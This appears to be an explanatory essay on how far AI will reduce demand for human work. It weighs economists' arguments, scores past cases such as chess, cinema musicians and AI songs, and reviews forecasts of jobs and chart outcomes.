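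Imas thinks of a job as a bundle of tasks, and expects AI to take over the paperwork and leave the human part. A doctor who now spends much of the day on insurance forms would have more time for patients, who would get better service.

Whether doctors keep their jobs as AI takes over their paperwork depends on how much more time patients want with them. Suppose a doctor spends 10 minutes with each patient and 30 minutes on that patient's paperwork. If AI does the paperwork, she can see four times as many people. The country will need as many doctors as before only if total consultation time quadruples, through more visits, longer visits or both. If visits double but stay the same length, it will need half as many doctors. Imas told Patel that hiring depends on how demand responds, and that economists do not have the data to predict it.

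Trammell doubts that a small human part in a mostly automated product will be worth much. He writes that a machine-made sweater with one human stitch stretches the idea of a taste for the human touch. A doctor who delivers a diagnosis is a much better case, since a frightened patient may want her there. Most people would probably place a waiter somewhere between the two.

### Today's rich and tomorrow's middle class

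Imas expects ordinary households to adopt some of the spending habits of today's rich if AI makes everyone richer. The rich wear handmade clothes, collect art by named artists and eat food that people have prepared by hand.

Trammell replied that the rich have spent more than the poor on human work in every century, but that nobody could ever tell from this how later generations would spend the same income. An American with $40,000 a year can afford far more than most people in medieval England could. But studying an English lord with 40 times the average income of his day would not have helped anyone predict how much of that $40,000 would go on human services, since the lord kept servants and musicians while the American has a car and a phone. Similarly, the middle class of the future may be richer than today's billionaires in most respects and still buy less human work than those billionaires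 do.

Imas thought the comparison with the lord was unfair because the lord had no cheap machine-made alternative, whereas rich people today can buy any mass-produced good and still choose human work. Trammell replied that they do so only because nobody has yet invented something they would prefer.

The evidence partly supports each man. Hubmer found that richer households favour labour-intensive goods, as Imas says. But he also found that labour's share of American income fell as the country grew richer, because new technology kept expanding the uses of machines. In what Hubmer calls the race between preferences and technology, technology has so far had the larger effect. The labour share is a total for the whole economy, so it doesn't show what happened to spending on nurses or teachers in particular.

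Imas explains the decline of craftsmen similarly. A machine-made chair did the same job as a handmade one for a fraction of the price, and most families were too poor to care who had made it. He expects buyers to turn back to human work once the basics are cheap enough. Many households can now afford a handmade chair, so that shift should already be visible, but Ozimek notes that the vast majority of furniture is still mass-produced.

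### Preferences that can give way

The economist Daniel Susskind asks what work would remain for people if machines did every task better. One of his answers is comparative advantage, which would apply even if nobody preferred human work. Lionel Messi should play football even if he is also the world's fastest knitter, because any hour he spent knitting would be an hour away from football. Machines should likewise do the tasks where their advantage over people is greatest and leave the rest to people. Susskind warns that the wages for this remaining work could be too low to live on.

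Susskind's other answers concern the way people want a task done rather than how well it is done. People may admire a ceiling more because a person painted it, or enjoy seeing someone push the limits of what humans can do, which is how he explains the survival of chess. They may also want the person listening to them to feel something. Susskind says AI is often already better than people at understanding emotions, but he thinks a machine couldn't share them without being conscious, and a dying patient may care mostly about the sharing.

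He also thinks that professionals overestimate this protection. Accountants used to meet their clients in person, and many assumed that clients valued the meeting. When tax software arrived, many clients turned out to have wanted a completed tax return rather than a meeting. Early resistance to cash machines likewise had little to do with a preference for tellers.

Susskind doesn't expect people to choose humans no matter how much better machines are. Someone who prefers a human doctor to an equally good machine might still choose a machine that caught twice as many cancers. Tastes can also change, and people may one day admire a piece of music because an AI wrote it. A forecast based on today's preferences assumes that neither effect will be large.

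Some people believe that humans ought to do certain work, regardless of what they would choose for themselves. According to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), James Riley asked 2,357 people about 940 occupations, and they supported automating roughly 30 percent of them with current AI. They considered only a handful off limits, including clergy and childcare. People may still buy the products of automation they don't support, so customers would not necessarily pay for a human in the other 70 percent.

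The law also protects some workers, whatever customers prefer. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) separates work that people value for human presence, or for the story of who made something, from work for which the law requires a licensed person to take the blame if something goes wrong. Imas agrees that such rules will protect lawyers for a while, whether or not clients like dealing with them. Trammell thinks the rules are temporary, because he expects societies that let AI do the work to outcompete the others.

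### Who will have the money

A preference for human work creates jobs only if the people who have it can pay. If AI's profits go to a small group of owners, the relational sector will depend on how much that group spends, and each owner can use only a limited amount of human service. Ozimek proposes that governments redistribute income and supplement low earners' pay with a wage subsidy, which would increase a modest demand for human work. He considers redistribution a political problem, not an economic one. Some of his readers thought he greatly underestimated the difficulty, given how strongly Americans have resisted much smaller transfers.

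The rich may also prefer to save. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg pays for martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, where it buys data centres. Trammell thinks people who save like this could come to decide where the money goes. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one spends enough that its wealth grows 3 percent a year while the other reinvests and grows 6 percent. After 50 years the second family owns about 81 percent of their combined wealth, and if it invests in data centres built by machines, its savings employ nobody.

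Imas replied that great fortunes have usually been given away, for libraries and other purposes, and that investing becomes less attractive once people have enough of what machines make. Trammell agreed that heirs and foundations have broken up fortunes in the past, but was less sure they would do so if the owners could live much longer.

Displaced workers would also need time to move. American telephone companies took about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, to replace their operators with automatic switches. Imas told Patel that the operators found other jobs, mostly at lower pay, and he told Lichtenberg that his hopeful version depends on the speed of change. Home health and personal care aides should number about 5.1 million by 2034, 17 percent more than in 2024. Economics of AI notes that the expansion of care comes partly from an ageing population and has not brought better wages or conditions.

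### What nobody has measured

Imas, who directs work on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told Patel that economists had been "famously terrible at forecasting". He gave the example of David Ricardo, who predicted two centuries ago that machines would take over the jobs of his day and leave people unemployed. Machines did take over those jobs, but a larger share of prime-age Americans had work in 2026 than at almost any time on record. Ricardo did not foresee what people would buy with the money that machines saved them.

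Economists most need to know how much people would pay to keep a human in a particular job once a machine could do all of it. Imas wants researchers to offer people the same service with different tasks automated and record what each version is worth to them. He says nobody has this information for more than a few products.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay each month for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The median was $8.99 for help at work and $2 for mental health and emotional support. This fits the idea that people want machines less where human contact matters more. But people may also be unwilling to pay much for emotional support because free chatbots already offer it, and the question did not cover what they would pay for a human.

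Chan and Cutler (2026) registered a more direct test in *AI as Doctors*. Their online survey, planned to run from February through July 2026, offered people choices between human and AI doctors at different prices and varied whether the doctor was familiar or new. The answers should put a dollar value on a human doctor in different medical situations, but they may overstate what people would really pay because the choices were hypothetical.

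## From the past record to a forecast

Chan and Cutler's survey may show how much people would pay for a human doctor. Until economists have similar figures for many more jobs, anyone forecasting demand for human work has to rely mostly on past cases. The table scores nine of these cases against the four readings of the prediction. The last column scores the opposite forecast, taken literally, that nobody will want the human version any more.

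A "firm" verdict is one that new evidence is unlikely to reverse. "Mixed" means the evidence conflicts or covers only part of the claim. "Too early" means audiences have had a good machine alternative for only a few years.

| Case | (a) Most of the audience stays | (b) Higher price at equal quality | (c) A paying niche | (d) Jobs hold up | Nobody wants the human version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
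| Live music and theatre, against film | No, firm | Mixed | Yes, firm | No for cinema musicians, firm | No, firm |
| Chess | Yes, firm | No data | Yes, firm | No data | No, firm |
| Go | No data | No data | Yes, firm | No data | No, firm |
| Virtual idols | Yes, mixed | No data | Yes, firm | Too early | No, firm |
| Pictures, stories and games | No for commercial pictures, firm | Mixed | Yes, firm | Too early | No, firm |
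| Companionship and therapy | Yes, mixed | Mixed | Yes, firm | Too early | No, firm |
| Bank tellers, against cash machines | No, firm | No data | Yes, mixed | No data | No, mixed |
| Customer service, against AI agents | Mixed | No data | Too early | Too early | Too early |
| Songs, against AI songs | Yes, mixed | No data | Yes, firm | Too early | No, firm |

The table omits synthetic actors because audiences have not yet had a fair choice between them and human ones. The "yes" for virtual idols under (a) assumes that a performer hidden behind an avatar counts as human.

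Reading (c) is the opposite of the literal forecast of collapse, and it has almost always proved right. But a musician can't learn from it whether she will be one of the survivors. Reading (d) comes closest to answering that question, and its only firm verdict went against the cinema musicians. Reading (b), the nearest of the four to a claim about the human premium, has no firm verdict.

Pessimists who predicted only that most of the audience would leave were right about theatre, commercial pictures and cash machines, but wrong about chess and, so far, about songs.

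### Why the verdicts don't add up to a success rate

Reading (c) has eight yeses in nine cases, reading (a) has four yeses and three noes, and reading (d) has no yeses in its one case, so the "success rate" depends mostly on the reading chosen. Even under a single reading, the cases are not a random sample of the work that machines have taken on.

Suppose machines learn to do the work of 100 trades, and 20 of those trades still support most of their people. If writers discuss 90 percent of the trades that lasted but only 15 percent of those that vanished, they will discuss 18 survivors and 12 losses. The survival rate will look like 60 percent when it is really 20. Chess is a favourite example partly because it thrived. Telephone operators spoke to callers every day until automatic switches arrived, yet hardly anyone mentions them when discussing whether the public prefers people. The bias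 can also run the other way, since Weber's weeping muse and harp-playing robot make good stories because he lost.

The cases also aren't independent, because five of the nine rows depend largely on the same few years of progress in generative AI. If the next models are much better, several of those verdicts could change together.

Vague wording causes as much trouble as selection. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes the grant-making organisation's mostly unsuccessful attempt to learn from forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Anyone can check a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. But a 1964 forecast of "wide access" to a central data store between 1971 and 1991 could be true of different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Lütke's "there will always be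 a demand" is similarly vague. Weber's promise of recovery within a year or two is one of the few predictions about human performers that included a date.

Three other problems that Open Philanthropy found apply here too:

- Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Someone who is right half the time has done well if she claimed 50 percent confidence and badly if she claimed 90.
- Nobody had a baseline for comparison. Forecasting that chess will still have professionals in ten years is about as daring as forecasting that the world will still have more than five billion people.
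- Forecasters had little reason to be accurate. Weber was defending his members' jobs, and Grainge runs a company that sells recordings by human musicians.

Published scores for past technology forecasts vary widely. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports a panel's judgments of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. About 80 percent of the computing and communication forecasts were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* gave forecasts from the 1990s an average accuracy of 0.76. Luu, who graded well-known futurists, put the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent. Some of this variation must come from how strictly each judge marked.

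Albright credits the good results in computing to trends that were already steady in 1967, as machines grew more capable and cheaper. Such trends should help forecast *Q* and *C*, the machine's lead in quality and price. They help much less with *h*, the premium, because nobody has a long series of measurements of how much extra people will pay for a human. Trends can also mislead. According to Luu, Kurzweil relied heavily on them and assumed that exponential progress would continue.

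Nearly all these studies examine whether a technology arrived, and hardly any examine whether people liked it. *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based by its own account on its author's impressions, argues that past futurists were far better at foreseeing what would be feasible than what its long-term social consequences would be. If so, a forecaster's good record on AI's abilities is no reason to trust their predictions about audiences. The closest to a broader test is Bryce Space and Technology's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which set out to check at least 400 forecasts, including economic and demographic ones. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned it, found its results hard to learn from too.

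### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster who wants to use the record anyway has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases that most resemble the new one. Someone forecasting demand for human therapists could compare them with chess players, because clients care who they are talking to. She could also compare them with bank tellers, whose customers turned out to care about getting cash rather than about the teller. The two comparisons lead to opposite forecasts, and the record doesn't show which one is right. Imas and Trammell disagreed about much the same thing when Imas called the ballerina the wrong reference class for nurses.

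Sorting the cases by their features might narrow the choice. Six features look promising.

Chess and go, both contests between people, still had paying audiences after machines beat the best human players. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to these two successes. That gives a probability of 3/4 that the next such contest will keep its paying audience. Even that is too high, because the rule only holds for independent cases, and chess and go are both old board games with established professional players.

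**A known maker.** Fans protested when Kizuna AI's voice changed, and viewers jeered when N3on announced an AI version of himself. These are only two cases, and neither has figures for lost income. By contrast, The Korea Daily's *AI music — '0 Copyright Fee' AI Track Claims #1 on Melon Chart* (2026) reports that a rock ballad by an AI act called MEOMURU spent three days in November at number one on the main chart of Melon, a large South Korean music platform, ahead of new releases by idol groups with strong fan bases. Two experienced ballad producers wrote the lyrics and directed the song, while AI supplied the melody, arrangement and vocals. Few listeners can have chosen the song because of its singer, although the chart doesn't show how many knew the vocals were AI-generated.

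Audiences may not need a familiar face if they know who made the work. "Golden", by the fictional K-pop group HUNTR/X from the film *KPop Demon Hunters*, reached number one on the Billboard Hot 100 in August 2025, and three real women sang it (Michigan Public, 2025).

Letting buyers choose has not reliably protected human workers, though buyers' choices are better evidence of what they want than suppliers' decisions are. Suppliers made the decision for cinema musicians and for Commonwealth Bank's chat workers, and the workers lost both times. In the four cases where buyers chose, they mostly stayed with people in chess but moved to machines for cash and commercial pictures, and from live theatre to film.

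**A small price gap.** A game against a person costs the same as one against a bot, and a human song costs a subscriber the same as an AI song. People mostly choose the human in both, though streaming services also steer listeners away from AI songs. Orchestras and plays cost far more than their rivals and lost to them. The price gap therefore fits two cases on each side, the best score of the six. But Conlon and Schwardmann's customers also faced no price difference, and they offered more for the AI's games.

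**A visible label** is the feature with the most experiments behind it and the weakest link to sales. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners who believed that music came from soundtracks gave it an average liking rating of 3.15, compared with 2.87 when the label said AI and 2.89 when there was no label. The AI label therefore barely lowered ratings. The soundtrack label raised them, but it may have made people think of films as well as human composers. The labels made no measurable difference to how intense people found the emotion. Fawaz's "Like a Prayer" is the only record here with sales evidence from both before and after disclosure, and it stayed near the top of its chart.

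Listeners seem to care who made a favourite album and hardly at all who made the music playing while they work. The evidence is indirect and comes only from streaming. MEOMURU's hit shows that a song can move from background to foreground listening. It began as background music for short videos, then topped YouTube's daily chart of popular music videos, and only afterwards climbed the charts of songs that people choose to play.

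Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of six yes-or-no features, which can combine in 64 ways. The features also tend to occur together. Chess has all six. It is a contest between famous players, the spectators choose, a bot costs no less, everyone knows who is human, and people give the game their attention. The cinema orchestra had almost none of them. Any one of the six could therefore explain why chess kept its audience and the orchestra lost its jobs.

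Cases that have some of the features but not others would be much more informative than another case like chess. Conlon and Schwardmann's games had equal prices, free choice and visible labels, but unknown makers. An experiment that gave the same anonymous designers a few months to win a following would directly test whether knowing the maker leads people to prefer human work.

### A worked forecast

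Even a perfect forecast of tastes would not settle how much work is left for people, because two other quantities matter. An identity connects them:

human work demanded = total consumption × human-made share × human hours per unit.

The numbers in this example are invented. A town buys 1,000 illustrations a year, all made by humans. Each takes 10 hours, for a total of 10,000 hours of work. AI then makes illustrations cheap, and the town buys 3,000 a year. The remaining illustrators make 30 percent of these, or 900. They use AI themselves, which halves their time per illustration to 5 hours. Their work now totals 4,500 hours, or 45 percent of the original (3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45).

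| Change to the example | Consumption | Human-made share | Hours per unit | Work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times | 30 percent | half | 0.45 |
| Consumption does not grow | same | 30 percent | half | 0.15 |
| Consumption grows sixfold | 6 times | 30 percent | half | 0.90 |
| Fewer buyers choose people | 3 times | 10 percent | half | 0.15 |
| More buyers choose people | 3 times | 60 percent | half | 0.90 |
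| AI speeds illustrators up more | 3 times | 30 percent | a quarter | 0.23 |
| AI does not speed illustrators up | 3 times | 30 percent | same | 0.90 |

Doubling any one factor doubles the result, so a forecaster who is certain about tastes but careless about the other two factors can still be badly wrong. To keep all 10,000 hours of work in this example, illustrators would need two thirds of a market three times as big. If every buyer kept choosing human illustrators, their hours would grow by half.

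Most of the loss in the example comes from illustrators working twice as fast, which has little to do with audiences. The town still buys 900 human-made illustrations, only 10 percent fewer than the 1,000 it used to buy. A human premium doesn't prevent the larger loss from faster work unless buyers also want the work done slowly.

Recorded music shows the same effect on a larger scale. For most of the twentieth century, people made all the songs on records, but one recording could serve millions of listeners, so the hours of human playing behind each hour of listening fell sharply. A forecaster who tracked only the human-made share of recorded music, which stayed at 100 percent, would have missed this. AI could similarly reduce the hours of human work behind each new recording, even for acts that everyone counts as human. Catlin reports that the rapper Tyga used AI on his album *$tarface*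 and compared the technology to the pitch-correction software Auto-Tune, while insisting that the writing and vocals were his own.

The human share can also fall without anyone losing work. If the town bought 9,000 illustrations and people still made 900 of them, the human share would be 10 percent, but they would still have 4,500 hours of work. So we can learn little about musicians' work from the large number of AI uploads to Deezer, because that work depends on how much of their music people play and pay for.

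Uncertainty about all three factors produces a very wide range of forecasts. If consumption grows to between two and five times its original level, the human share ends between 10 and 60 percent, and hours per unit fall by zero to three quarters, the remaining work could be anywhere from 5 percent to three times the original amount. Past cases help mainly with estimating the human share. Hours of work don't fully determine income, because pay per hour could rise for the illustrators who remain or fall as others compete for their places.

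### Forecasts that are still open

Forecasts of what AI can do inform the estimates of *Q*, *C* and the hours per unit, while forecasts of what people will want inform those of the human share and total consumption. Surveys and betting sites now provide both kinds of forecast, with dates and numbers.

On capability, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, who together gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could create a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. Listeners in Deezer's 2025 test could hardly tell AI tracks from a human one, so this milestone has probably come early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) asked 339 experts about a wider range of events. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize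 Problems in mathematics.

Expert surveys deserve some caution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that rewording a question can change the answers substantially, and that experts have no track record at predicting human-level AI. Experts also disagreed on the mathematics question, where a quarter of the panel gave a probability of 81 percent or more and another quarter gave 30 percent or less. Nearly everyone can at least agree on whether a mathematics problem has been solved, but we could know that a machine can write a song indistinguishable from a human's and still not know how many people will play it.

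Forecasts about AI songs on the charts come closer to measuring demand. On the last day of 2025, the critic Aisha Harris predicted that a song the public knew to be wholly AI-generated would enter the Hot 100 in 2026, according to Improve the News' *Will an AI-Generated Song Chart on the Billboard Hot 100 Before 2027?*. In mid-May the betting site Kalshi put the chance that an AI-generated song would chart that year at 45.4 percent, and "Rubberz" then entered the chart.

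Kalshi's forecast can be scored because it gave a probability, which Lütke's sentence did not. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If "Rubberz" qualifies, Kalshi's forecast scores (1 − 0.454)², or about 0.30, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. One question isn't enough to judge how accurate a market is.

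It is harder to say whether Harris was right. Fenix Flexin admitted using AI but maintained that it had nothing to do with the recording process. Medasin, the producer who exposed him, thought Flexin had layered his real voice over the program's output to make the song look legitimate. A song that includes a human voice may not be wholly AI-generated, and for months many listeners didn't know what they were hearing.

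Other chart questions remain open. In August 2026, the 911 participants in *Will an AI-created song chart in the top 20*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, gave a 26 percent chance that an AI song would reach the top 20 of the Hot 100 before 2027. One reason the site lists for expecting this is a survey in which 50 to 60 percent of listeners aged 18 to 44 reported listening to 2.5 to 3 hours of AI music a week. That is hard to reconcile with Apple's figure of less than 0.5 percent of listening, and looks like another case of people misreporting what they do. In December 2024, the 86 forecasters on Metaculus' *By 2050, will at least 25% of Year-End Billboard Hot 100 songs* (2022) gave a 65 percent chance that AI would be the main composer of at least a quarter of the year's biggest hits by 2050.

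The answers to these questions increasingly depend on the charts' rules as well as the public's taste. Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026) reports that ARIA's head urged radio stations to adopt similar rules, and that a group of record labels including the three largest had proposed a "substantially human made" test for chart songs. If Billboard adopted such a test, an AI song could be the most played in the country and still count as a "no". The composer of a hit can also choose not to disclose using AI, which would push the 2050 answer toward "no" as well.

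The forecast for companionship is clearer. Tetlock and Karger's median expert expected 15 percent of American adults to use AI for companionship daily by 2030, about two and a half times the share when the forecast was made. The result will still depend on what counts as companionship. Elon University's definition includes role-playing a difficult conversation and asking for relationship advice, as well as turning to AI when lonely. Reaching 15 percent also wouldn't show that people had given up friends or therapists, since someone can use a chatbot every day and still see both.

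Forecasts of jobs bear on reading (d), but they combine everything that affects employment. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* forecasts that American employment will rise 1 percent by 2027, then fall to 0.5 percent below its starting point by 2030 and 4 percent below by 2035. When the hub opened, Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reported a forecast of about −3 percent for 2035, while the government's statisticians projected growth of about 3 percent. Metaculus' forecasters expected the occupations most exposed to AI to shrink by 17.2 percent and the least exposed to grow by 4.6 percent.

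*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists and AI experts by the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. A majority of the economists expected customer service clerk jobs to decline between 2025 and 2030, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. The economists also forecast the share of adults in the labour force, which is now 62.6 percent. Their median forecast for 2050 was 59.2 percent if AI progress is slow and 55.0 percent if it is rapid.

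Even when the economists assumed rapid progress, their forecasts ranged from 45.5 percent at the 10th percentile to 61.0 percent at the 90th. That 15.5-point range is almost four times the gap between the median forecasts for slow and rapid progress, so most of the disagreement would remain even if the economists agreed on what AI can do. Some of it is about how much human work people will still want, though ageing and government policy also matter.

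CISAC's forecast of creators' losses to AI will be very hard to check, despite its apparent precision. GEMA's *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* reports that CISAC's study puts 21 percent of film and television creators' revenue at risk by 2028 and the cumulative loss over five years at €22 billion. That loss is measured against what creators would have earned without AI, which nobody will be able to observe. CISAC's *Study on the impact of Gen AI in Music & Audiovisual* shows that the royalty societies behind the work also helped to build and validate its assumptions, alongside interviews and workshops with 50 industry professionals.

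Better questions would specify a reading, a number, a date and a source of data. For (a), forecasters could estimate the share of genuine plays on Deezer that will go to fully AI-generated songs in 2028. For (b), they could estimate the average premium for a human-made print in a repeat of Imas and Mandel's auction, using pictures that bidders can't tell apart. Reading (c) would need a minimum size, such as 1,000 grandmasters still active in 2035, because otherwise it will come true whatever happens. For (d), they could use the same count of employed musicians and composers as Ozimek, and would only have to say whether they mean the total or the number per head.
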